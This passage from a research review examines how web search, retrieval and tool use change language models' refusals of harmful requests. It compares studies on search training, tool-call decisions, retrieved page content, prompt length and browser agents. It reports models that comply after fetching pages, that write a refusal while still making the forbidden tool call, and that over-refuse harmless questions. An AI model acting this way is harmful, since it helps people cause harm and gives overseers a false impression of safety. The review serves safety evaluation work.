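Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that training on harmless questions can weaken a model's safety. The training also made the agent search more often, and the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent searched in response to about 70% of the harmful requests in the two sets.

A similar experiment found much less damage to refusal. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to search, starting from versions that already refused harmful requests. A judge scored the strength of each refusal from 0 to 100, and the figures here are average scores, not the percentage of requests refused. With a local copy of Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B went from 91.8 before search training to 92.5 after it, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 96.2 to 97.1.

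The trained models largely inherited their refusals from the earlier training. They also inherited a tendency to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. Given a request about money laundering, the trained Qwen model declined and then searched for the consequences of money laundering. Because an agent can search and still give a safe answer, a high rate of searching is not by itself a sign of danger. Yang and colleagues also found that deliberate attacks easily broke down this inherited safety.

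With live Google results instead of Wikipedia, Qwen's refusal score was lower after search training (91.1) than before it (95.8). But the original model's scores differed by 4 points between the two set-ups, so a change of this size is weak evidence of harm. The judge's scores may also understate the damage. Yang and colleagues compared them with human ratings and found that the judge often scored a refined search query as a refusal, which would make models that search a lot look safer than they are.

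Several differences between the studies could explain why Zhan and colleagues found a clearer decline. They used different requests and a different judge, and they counted unsafe answers instead of averaging the strength of refusals. Their prompts were also more permissive, telling the model to support "ANY user instruction" in the preprint of *SafeSearch*, while Yang and colleagues' prompt told it to answer the question. Zhan and colleagues used the permissive wording in every setup they tested, so it can't by itself explain the differences between those setups, though it may have raised the rate of unsafe answers in all of them.

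The more worrying result in Yang and colleagues' study is that models that mostly refused in their written answers still searched for harmful material. Even without any attack, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, despite a refusal score of 97.2. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries. A refusal rate that covers only the written answer would not include these searches.

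### When a model calls the tool

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues studied tool admission, the decision to call a tool. They gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests based on HarmBench. Each request included the address of a real page on the subject and asked the model to use it. A harmless version only asked the model to summarise the same page.

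The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, which shows they could use the tool, but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful ones.

A model that holds back may still answer harmfully from memory, so Nawal and colleagues add the two routes to harm together:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm given call) + P(no call and harm)

Granite-3.1-8B, a model from IBM, called the search tool for 131 of the 296 requests (44.3%). The judge marked 90 of those 131 answers as harmful (68.7%), which is 30.4% of all requests. Granite also gave about 36 harmful answers without calling the tool (12.2% of all requests), so it gave harmful answers to 42.6% of requests in total.

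Mistral-7B answered 67.2% of all requests harmfully, the third-highest rate of the seven models, but it ranks as the safest if only harmful answers that followed a search are counted. It called the search tool for only 23 requests and answered all 23 harmfully, which is 7.8% of the total. It also gave harmful answers to 176 of the 273 requests for which it didn't search.

| Model | Called the tool | Harmful, among calls | Harmful after a call, of all requests | Harmful without a call, of all requests | Harmful in total |
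|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 12.2 | 42.6 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 76.8 | 64.9 | 4.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 51.1 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 100.0 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 86.8 | 78.0 | 0.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 78.2 | 54.4 | 1.4 | 55.7 |

For most of these models, nearly all the harmful answers came after a search call. Mistral-7B is an exception. Harmful answers without a search call add 11.2 points to the average model's total, but only about 3 points if Mistral-7B is left out.

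Averaged over the seven models, 74.5% of the answers after a call were harmful. This average gives Mistral-7B's 23 calls the same weight as Mistral-Nemo's 266, but pooling all the calls gives a similar figure, about 72%. The threshold for harm makes a bigger difference. A score of 3, the lowest that counted as harmful, can describe an answer that engages with the request without being plainly dangerous. With a threshold of 4, the average fell to 59.5%. The two Llama models' rates changed most, with Llama-3.2-3B's falling from 51.1% to 17.9%.

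The 74.5% shows that once these models had decided to fetch the page, they usually went on to give a harmful answer, and few of them reliably refused at that point. It does not measure how much harm the tool causes, because the study has no closed-book answers to the same requests for comparison. The models may have called the tool mainly for requests they would have answered harmfully anyway.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with three commercial models. GPT-4.1 called the tool for 44.1% of the harmful requests, and it called the tool and then gave a harmful answer for 19.3% of all requests. The corresponding figures were 38.2% and 29.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 21.3% and 7.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's 7.8% equals Mistral-7B's figure for harmful answers after a call, but the reported results for the commercial models omit harmful answers given without a call, so they don't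 show how often any of these models answered harmfully overall.

### Searching without an address

Asking a model to open a specific page makes a tool call more likely, so Nawal and colleagues removed the address and left only the harmful request. The tool was still available, but the model had to come up with an address itself to call it.

When they were given no address, six of the seven models still tried to fetch material for between 16.2% and 58.1% of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B did so for 0.7%. Every model made fewer calls than when it had an address, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 69.6% to 16.2%, so the supplied address accounts for many of the calls in the main experiment.

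This version is closer to ordinary search, but the models produced an address instead of a query, and the program returned the stored page whatever address they gave. Nawal and colleagues measured only the calls in this test, not how often harmful answers followed.

### What in the request affects the decision

To find out what makes a model hold back, Nawal and colleagues divided each of 147 of the requests into three parts: the harmful subject, the action the user wanted, and a detail that made the request more specific. They replaced the subject or the action with neutral wording, or deleted the detail, in every combination, which gave eight versions of each request, all with the same page address.

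Each part's effect is the difference between the average calling rate for the four versions with it and the average for the four without it. On average, the seven models called the tool 84.0% of the time when the action's wording was neutral and 64.9% when it was harmful, a difference of 19 points. The harmful subject lowered the calling rate by 8 points and the specific detail lowered it by 7. The action also had the largest effect in all three commercial models, at 23 to 51 points.

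The averages don't show how much the effect of each part depends on the others. Adding only the harmful subject to an otherwise neutral request lowered the calling rate from 86.3% to 84.8%. The rate was lowest, at 48.8%, when the request contained all three parts. Deleting the detail from that request raised the rate to 66.3%, even though the subject and action remained.

Nawal and colleagues confirmed that a harmful subject alone was not enough to stop most models from fetching a page. They tested requests that kept the harmful subject but asked for something protective or educational, and six of the seven models called the tool for at least 99.7% of them. This is desirable because people often have good reasons to research dangerous subjects. It also suggests that these models were doing more than matching alarming keywords.

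Replacing the action changes the meaning of a request as well as its words, and sometimes makes the sentence less natural, so the 19-point effect could reflect some recognition of harmful intent or a learned reaction to particular verbs. The effect varied widely between models. It was 40 points in Llama-3.2-3B and under 3 in Mistral-Nemo, while in Mistral-7B the harmful action slightly increased calling.

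### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also write a refusal and call the tool in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the calls the seven models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal on safety grounds. The share was 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo and 11.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. None of Mistral-7B's 23 calls came with a refusal of this kind.

A judge that read only the text of that turn would count a third of these calls as refusals. The immediate harm is small if the tool only reads pages, because the model still has to write an answer after the page arrives. But a tool that can send messages or make payments could complete the action before anyone reads the refusal.

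The models made all of these calls before seeing the page, so its contents cannot explain the decision to fetch it but can still affect the answer that follows.

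## Does it matter what the retrieved pages say?

The content of a retrieved page strongly affects the model's answer. Models give many more harmful answers when the page contains what the user asked for, while pages on unrelated subjects usually add little or no risk. The evidence is mixed on pages that cover the subject of a harmful request without supplying what it asks for. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that such pages made only one of five models clearly less safe, but Nawal and colleagues found that even pages opposing the request raised the average harmfulness of answers in seven of eight models.

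### Pages that contain the answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions in RAG-Safety-Bench from Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five open-weight models on 346 of the 987 questions, a subset that covers 20 types of harm more evenly than the full set. Each prompt contained either no articles (the closed-book condition), the one article with the answer, two or three articles on the same topic without the answer, or up to three random articles.

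Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the documents and judged that none of the same-topic sets answered their questions. The articles meant to contain the answer did so fully for 58% of the questions and partly for the other 42%.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were accurate, meaning they conveyed at least one of the specific names or methods in a reference answer. It measures correct harmful answers, not how harmful the answers were judged to be.

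| Model | Closed-book | Article with the answer | Same-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model answered far more questions correctly with the right article. With random articles, accuracy fell well below what the models achieved with no articles at all. Gemma answered about a quarter of the questions correctly from memory, but only 2% when its prompt contained random articles. It presumably still had the knowledge, but it mostly followed the prompt's instruction to use only the documents provided.

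The harmfulness of the answers followed a similar pattern. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three judges flagged it. All five models were least safe with the article that contained the answer and safest with random articles. Unsafe answers tended to increase most from the closed-book level on technical subjects such as explosives, chemical weapons, drugs and cyberattacks, where a model is less likely to know the details already. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm.

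With same-topic articles, the unsafe-response rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral were near or below their closed-book levels. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen2.5-7B's rate clearly increased. Qwen was the third safest of the five models in the closed-book test, so the increase would have been hard to predict from that result.

With the same-topic articles, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five more correct answers out of 346. Most of the additional unsafe answers therefore probably didn't contain the specific information the user wanted. In one chemical weapons case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the details and then gave general steps of its own. An answer like this fails to refuse the request, but it may be less useful to someone planning harm than a correct answer copied from an article.

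### Declining because the documents lack the answer

The unsafe-response rate was low with random articles partly because models said they could not find the answer, a reply that was generally most common in this condition. To count such replies, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a Claude model sort 4,065 refusals by reason: safety, lack of information, or other.

Closed-book, Phi declined to answer a question about violence because the subject was harmful, and it suggested where to seek support. When given the same question with random articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but only the first gives any sign that the model would still decline if a search found the answer. A developer who tested a model on a poor document collection could easily mistake the second kind of reply for the result of good safety training.

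Putting the answer in the prompt tests refusal better, because missing information can't explain a refusal, at least when the article fully answers the question. By the accuracy measure, Llama and Phi withheld the answer in nearly 60% of these cases, and Ministral did so in fewer than 10%.

Two people checked 100 of the Claude model's labels, and each agreed with about 85% of them. Nearly all the disagreements were over replies that the checkers didn't consider refusals. These replies typically began with an apology for having no relevant documents but then gave an informative answer. The count of replies that declined for lack of information is therefore probably somewhat too high.

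### How much the judges disagree

The kappa scores of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of judges are easier to interpret with the formula for kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of answers on which the judges agree and e is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of all answers and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 19.6%. For this pair,

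e = 0.141 × 0.196 + 0.859 × 0.804 = 0.718

Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, the highest of the three pairs, which means they agreed on about 90% of the answers (p ≈ 0.90). But most answers were plainly harmless and so easy to agree on. The same figures imply that the two judges flagged the same 12% or so of the answers, so Llama Guard passed roughly four in ten of those that WildGuard flagged as harmful.

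The disagreement is larger for some subjects. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud, while the other two judges flagged 15% and 16%. On chemical weapons it flagged the most answers, 33%, compared with 16% for Llama Guard and 19% for WildGuard. The researchers ran ShieldGemma with four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of these clearly covers fraud. A majority vote only partly solves this problem, because an answer about fraud will usually count as unsafe only if both of the other judges flag it.

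The judges also missed answers that contained the harmful information. Averaged over all models and conditions, 24% of answers were accurate, but the judges marked only 17% as unsafe by majority vote. They missed some accurate answers because the model had added a note that the information was for educational purposes. Any one judge's absolute unsafe-response rate could therefore easily be several percentage points too low or too high, though the trends across conditions were similar under all three judges.

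### Pages that oppose the request

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues used ordinary web pages instead of encyclopedia articles. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and had a language model write search queries for each. GPT-4 then rated the pages from 1 to 5 on both topical relevance and stance. The researchers kept 1,405 pages with a relevance of at least 3, aiming for one page at each level of stance for every request. People rated 300 of the pages again and agreed fairly well with GPT-4 (a kappa of 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance).

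GPT-4 rated each page's "stance" as if the page were a model's answer to the request. The name is slightly misleading, because the scale largely measures how much of the request the page fulfils. A page scores 1 if it argues against the act or warns about it, 2 if it discusses the subject without providing what the user wants, and 5 if it provides exactly that.

Eight open-weight models fetched the pages through a tool, and GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness. The table shows the average scores. The off-topic pages had a relevance of 1.

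| Model | Closed-book | Off-topic page | Stance 1 (opposing) | Stance 2 | Stance 3 | Stance 4 | Stance 5 (enabling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 1.84 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.65 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
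| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.36 | 1.97 | 2.42 | 2.61 | 2.51 | 2.81 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| Average | 1.80 | 1.72 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.91 |

An opposing page raised the average score by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox, because one would expect a page full of warnings to make a model more careful. Enabling pages raised the score further, to 2.91. But most of that increase had already appeared at stance 2, where pages only discuss the subject, and the average was flat from stance 2 to stance 4. For these requests, whether a page was on the right subject seems to have mattered more than how much usable material it contained.

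The off-topic pages support this reading. They were about malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a software vulnerability, and they ranged from opposing to enabling. The average score with them was 1.72, slightly below the closed-book level. On average, text about a dangerous subject had little effect unless the request was about the same subject. Two of the Qwen models still scored 0.2 to 0.3 points above closed-book with off-topic pages, so something other than the topic, such as the tool or its instructions, probably accounts for part of their increase.

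The paradoxical increase with opposing pages was statistically reliable in only five of the eight models, and Gemma showed no increase. The size of the increase is also uncertain. For all four Qwen models, the difference between the two averages in the table is above the study's 95% confidence interval. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the difference is 0.93 and the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.77. This may be because the intervals cover only the requests for which the researchers had found an opposing page, while the closed-book averages cover all 320. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26 points, so the typical increase may be closer to that than to the 0.45 in the table.

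Comparisons between levels of stance have another weakness, which Nawal and colleagues acknowledge. Each level uses different pages, which differ in length, source and vocabulary as well as stance.

### Where the harmful details come from

An opposing page contains little that would help someone cause harm, so a model that answers harmfully after reading one must be getting the details elsewhere. Nawal and colleagues propose that the page's topic activates related knowledge from the model's training. In one of their examples, a model refused to write a threatening message but wrote one after reading a page on how staff should respond to such threats.

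They tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with 100 requests for each. The opposing page raised the harmfulness score for 26 requests with the smaller model and 28 with the larger one. In these cases, the pages averaged 2.35 on the same scale and the answers 4.15 for the smaller model, compared with 1.93 and 4.29 for the larger one. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page.

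This is good evidence that the models didn't simply copy the pages, but it exaggerates the contrast a little. The researchers chose cases in which the answer had become more harmful, so we would expect those answers to score high. A model that closely paraphrased a page would also produce mostly new three-word sequences.

To see what information the models could provide on their own, the researchers removed their tendency to refuse and gave them the same requests without a page. The answers the models gave with opposing pages shared more words with these unrestricted answers than with the pages in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger. These samples are small, and two answers by the same model to the same request tend to be similar in style as well as in the information they contain.

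A related test used all 100 requests. With an opposing page, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 4.15 on requests that its unrestricted version could answer harmfully and 2.25 on the others. Part of this gap could arise because models answer some requests more readily in any condition. After the researchers adjusted for closed-book scores, the remaining correlation was moderate for the larger model (0.36) but weak and statistically unreliable for the smaller one (0.12).

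The keyword-masking test is more direct. GPT-4o rewrote each opposing page, replacing terms about the harmful subject with neutral placeholders but keeping the warnings and sentence structure. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's reply would start with a word typical of refusals.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.83 | 0.92 |
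| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Opposing page with subject terms masked | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Masking the subject terms restored most of the lost probability of refusal even though the warnings were still there, so the warnings didn't cause the drop. Refusal also stayed fairly high when the same tool call fetched an unrelated page, so the call itself explains only a small part of the drop.

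This test may overcount refusals because its list of refusal words includes openings such as "I'm" and "Sorry". A model that reads a masked or unrelated page may begin with an apology because the page lacks the information it needs. The test would count that as a refusal, as a crude count would in RAG-Safety-Bench. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from more replies about missing information. It is also unclear how the study chose its requests. It describes them as 50 cases of the paradox per model from the same pool of 100, but it had counted only 26 and 28 such cases there.

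Together, the tests make it likely that these two models supplied most of the harmful detail from memory and that the page's subject led them to do so. Nawal and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on other model families, where the paradox was mostly weaker.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Half of the models in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* are from the Qwen2.5 family, compared with one in five in RAG-Safety-Bench. Opposing pages raised the average score of the four Qwen models by 0.70 points and that of the other four by 0.20. The table compares results for the three models that appear in both studies when the retrieved pages lack the answer. The last two columns show the change in harmfulness score from closed-book.

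| Model | Unsafe-response rate with same-topic articles | Opposing pages (stance 1) | Pages that only discuss the subject (stance 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clearly above closed-book | +0.93 | +1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near or below closed-book | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Near or below closed-book | −0.05 | +0.40 |

The two studies broadly agree on all three models when the pages are opposing. But a neutral Wikipedia article that lacks the answer probably more closely resembles a stance 2 page, and Llama and Gemma also became more harmful with those pages. The Llama figures are hard to interpret because nearly half of its replies in this study were stray tool calls instead of prose. The mix of models can't be the whole explanation, at least for Gemma.

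The type of request probably matters too. RAG-Safety-Bench asks for specific facts and, by design, excludes requests to compose harmful content. A model can give little help if it doesn't know the fact and can't find it in the documents. HarmBench includes many requests to write something, such as misinformation or harassment. A page on the subject can supply names and context for these even if it argues the opposite. This would explain why having the answer in the documents made such a large difference in RAG-Safety-Bench, while scores hardly changed between stance 2 and stance 4.

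Some independent evidence supports this. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on harmful instructions accompanied by long documents. On average, the models responded safely 46.3% of the time when asked to answer a question, but less than 30% of the time when asked to generate, brainstorm, summarise or rewrite text.

Of the 320 HarmBench requests, 80 are for copyrighted text, but these are unlikely to have produced the paradox. The open-weight models often complied with them closed-book, with an average score of 3.14, which left less room for a retrieved page to make their responses worse.

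The instructions differed too. RAG-Safety-Bench required models to answer "using only the provided documents", which gives a model an easy way to decline when the documents don't contain the answer. Nawal and colleagues used the looser phrase "based on the content". An and colleagues found that allowing a model to use its own knowledge made little difference, which counts against this explanation. But some of their retrieved paragraphs contained the answer, and the permission should matter most when the documents don't. Rerunning RAG-Safety-Bench with the looser wording would be a simple test of whether the instructions affect refusals.

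Different scoring methods may account for some of the remaining difference. RAG-Safety-Bench counts an answer as either safe or unsafe, while a harmfulness score can rise from 1 to 2 when a model replaces a flat refusal with a warning and some general information. Many such changes would raise the average without adding any answers that a yes-or-no judge would flag. These changes do not fully explain the paradox in the Qwen cases that the researchers examined closely, where the answers averaged over 4, but they may account for much of the effect in models whose averages rose by only a few tenths of a point. Unreliable scoring is a less likely explanation, because a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o in 92% of cases on whether an answer scored 3 or more.

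The choice of models and the type of request seem the most important of these reasons. The evidence for the choice of models is stronger, because the two studies can be compared on the same models. No experiment has yet varied the type of request while keeping the pages and instructions the same.

### Whether a long prompt is enough

RAG-Safety-Bench gives some evidence that retrieved pages don't weaken refusal merely by making prompts longer. The article with the answer appeared alone, while nearly every same-topic prompt contained three articles, each with the same length limit. The condition with fewer documents produced the most unsafe answers, so length can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

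Prompt length and the instructions given to the models both weaken the evidence from random articles. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's example, the three random articles total about 8,300 characters and the three same-topic articles about 33,900. If this is typical, the random prompts were much shorter. The instruction to use only the documents also made it easy for models to say that the answer was missing. The low rate of unsafe answers shows that a moderate amount of irrelevant text did no harm under that instruction, but it doesn't show what happens with very long prompts.

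*LongSafety* pairs each of its 1,543 harmful instructions with longer web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. Adding the documents lowered the share of safe answers for all 16 models, by 12 to 61 percentage points. GPT-4o's share, for example, fell from 73.7% to 40.4%.

The scoring exaggerates these drops. With documents, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after. Lu and colleagues counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without documents, one safe answer was enough. GPT-4o was safe in 73.7% of cases without documents, so if the documents had no effect and the two answers failed independently, it would have been safe in 54.3% of cases with them (0.737 × 0.737). Its actual rate was well below that, so the documents must have had a real effect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives 80.8%, close to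 the measured 77.7%, so the stricter rule could explain most of its decline.

To separate the effect of content from that of length, Lu and colleagues gave four models 400 instructions with either no text or one of three equally long texts: random words, a document on another subject, or the original relevant document. All four models were least safe with the relevant document, and random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The kind of text affected the GPT-4o models' safety much more than the Llama-3.1 models'. For the Llama models, adding any long text seems to have had much of the effect of adding a relevant document.

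A second experiment varied the length of the text. The researchers added paragraphs from long documents, starting with the most relevant. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed. This suggests that the relevance of the text affected these models more than its length, and it fits An and colleagues' finding that one paragraph was often enough. The Llama-3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew, even though each addition was less relevant than the last.

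Length alone seems to weaken safety in some models, mainly when the text runs to thousands of words. But length doesn't explain why relevant text weakens safety more than unrelated text of the same length, or why a few hundred words can be enough to weaken it.

Length might matter partly because it makes harmful material harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Alexander Fraser (2025) gave three small models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. When the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones. The models were also better at finding harmful sentences near the beginning of the list than near the end.

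The experiment measured detection, not refusal. None of the sentences was a request to the model, and a real RAG prompt normally separates the user's question from the documents. The result makes it plausible that a harmful request attracts less attention in a long prompt, but it doesn't show that this causes models to comply.

### When the retrieved text is itself harmful

Pages found on Wikipedia or through ordinary searches are often only partly useful for causing harm. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested a much more harmful collection, which combined Wikipedia text with harmful passages written by a language model, one for each of 520 harmful requests. A retriever picked up to ten passages for each request, and most of those it picked were harmful.

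All three models tested gave harmful answers more often with the passages than without them. A judge flagged 67.1% of Llama-3-8B's answers when the model was given ten passages. In An and colleagues' study, the figure for the same model was 31.5% with unsafe Wikipedia paragraphs. The two studies used different requests and different versions of the judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model's refusals depend heavily on the quality of the collection it retrieves from.

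The 67.1% is probably close to the highest figure retrieval would produce for this model, because each passage was written to fulfil a particular request. BehnamGhader and colleagues note that retrievers may also favour text written by language models, which would make these passages easier to find than real harmful pages.

Harmful text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions on subjects such as medicine, chemistry and law with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages and were most common for questions about chemistry.

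The figure for Llama is much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary use, because most of the prompts contained at least one harmful passage. But it shows that some models react to harmful content anywhere in the prompt, including text the user didn't write. A model that hardly reacts to harmful passages, like Qwen1.5, will be more helpful to someone with a harmless question, but those passages may also be less likely to make it refuse a harmful one.

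## Does the tool setting lower refusal when the content is the same?

The tool setting can lower refusal even when the content is the same, but how much depends on what the tools can do. On average, models gave slightly more harmful answers when they fetched a web page themselves than when researchers pasted the same page into the prompt. Refusal fell much further when models were shown tools for carrying out the harmful act, even before they received any page.

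### Browser agents

Early evidence came from agents that operate a web browser. In 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o 100 harmful browser tasks. It complied with 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The comparison doesn't show which part of the agent caused the difference.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a browser agent to GPT-4o step by step to find what lowered refusal. They ran ten harmful requests three times each and mainly had people judge the results. As a plain chatbot, GPT-4o clearly refused in all 30 runs. Clear refusals fell to 93% when the system prompt repeated the user's goal, to 73% when the model also had to choose its actions one at a time, and to 53% when it also received a record of its actions and the pages it had seen.

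GPT-4o still refused every time when the system prompt described the available actions, unless the prompt also contained the user's goal. All of this evidence is weak because no step changed the outcome of more than six runs, and repeated runs of the same request tend to turn out alike. The last step also gave the model page content, so it doesn't isolate the tool setting.

The complete agent carried out the harmful task in 33% of runs on mock websites but only 3% on real ones, even though it clearly refused in just 10% of the runs on real sites. Chiang and colleagues suggest that real pages were too complicated for it. The low refusal rate led to little harm because the agent was not very capable, but agents have improved a great deal since early 2025.

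### Refusing in words and making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models wrote with what they did in the same run. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in regulated fields such as medicine and finance. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message.

All six models sometimes refused in words while still calling a tool. One version of the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool. Even with this prompt, it happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful runs, or about one in twenty. Nawal and colleagues had seen small open-weight models refuse in words while fetching a page, and this result extends the pattern to much stronger models.

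The mismatch can arise because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the first message after all the tool calls had ended. A model could open a set of patient records and then decline to pass them on, but they counted opening the records as the violation.

The study also can't show whether tools lower refusal, because it didn't test the same requests without tools. Most of its requests used attack techniques, so its rates don't apply to plain requests.

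Cartagena and Teixeira compared a neutral system prompt, the cautious one and one that encouraged tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied between prompts by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 points in the most sensitive. Experiments that add a tool usually also add instructions for using it, and these results show that instructions alone can have a large effect.

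### The same page by three routes

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues kept the page the same and changed only how it reached the model. They used the same requests, stored pages and eight models as in their comparison of page stance. Each page reached the model in three ways:

- **Pasted:** The prompt contained the text of the page, followed by the harmful request.
- **Fetched for the request:** One message gave the page's address and the harmful request. The model fetched the page and then answered.
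- **Fetched beforehand:** The first message only asked the model to fetch the page. The harmful request came in the next message.

The table shows the average harmfulness scores across pages of every stance.

| Model | No page | Pasted | Fetched for the request | Fetched beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.82 |
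| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.44 |

The average score rose by 0.86 points when models fetched the page for the harmful request. This rise has two parts:

2.66 − 1.80 = (2.47 − 1.80) + (2.66 − 2.47)

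0.86 = 0.67 + 0.19

The text alone accounts for 0.67 points, or 78% of the rise, and fetching it with the tool adds the other 0.19. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

Pasting the page raised the score in all eight models. Fetching it instead raised the average score by another 0.19 points, but mostly because of the three smaller Qwen models. Those three scored 0.43 points higher on average when they fetched the page than when it was already in the prompt, compared with 0.05 points for the other five models. Qwen2.5-32B, Granite and Llama scored slightly lower when they fetched the page, though none of these differences was statistically reliable. Llama's many stray tool calls also make its scores hard to interpret.

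Answers had an average score of 2.44 when pages were fetched through a tool before the harmful request, almost the same as when pages were pasted in. Answers were more harmful on average only when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request.

### Commitment bias

Nawal and colleagues attribute this additional harm to **commitment bias**. They propose that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has fetched a page for it, because it has already begun to carry the request out. Seven of the eight models scored higher when they fetched the page for the request than when they fetched it beforehand, while Granite showed no reliable difference. The average gap across all eight was 0.22 points. Within the Qwen family, the gap shrank from 0.41 points in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest.

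The two kinds of fetching differ in other ways, so the researchers ran several controls. They used six of the models and the pages that most enabled the harmful act, which is why the scores below are higher than those in the previous table.

| Sequence of messages | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Page fetched for the request | 2.95 |
| Harmless greeting, then page fetched for the request | 2.85 |
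| Page fetched beforehand | 2.66 |
| Page fetched beforehand, then one unrelated question | 2.55 |
| Page fetched beforehand, then two unrelated questions | 2.53 |
| Unrelated page fetched beforehand | 1.74 |

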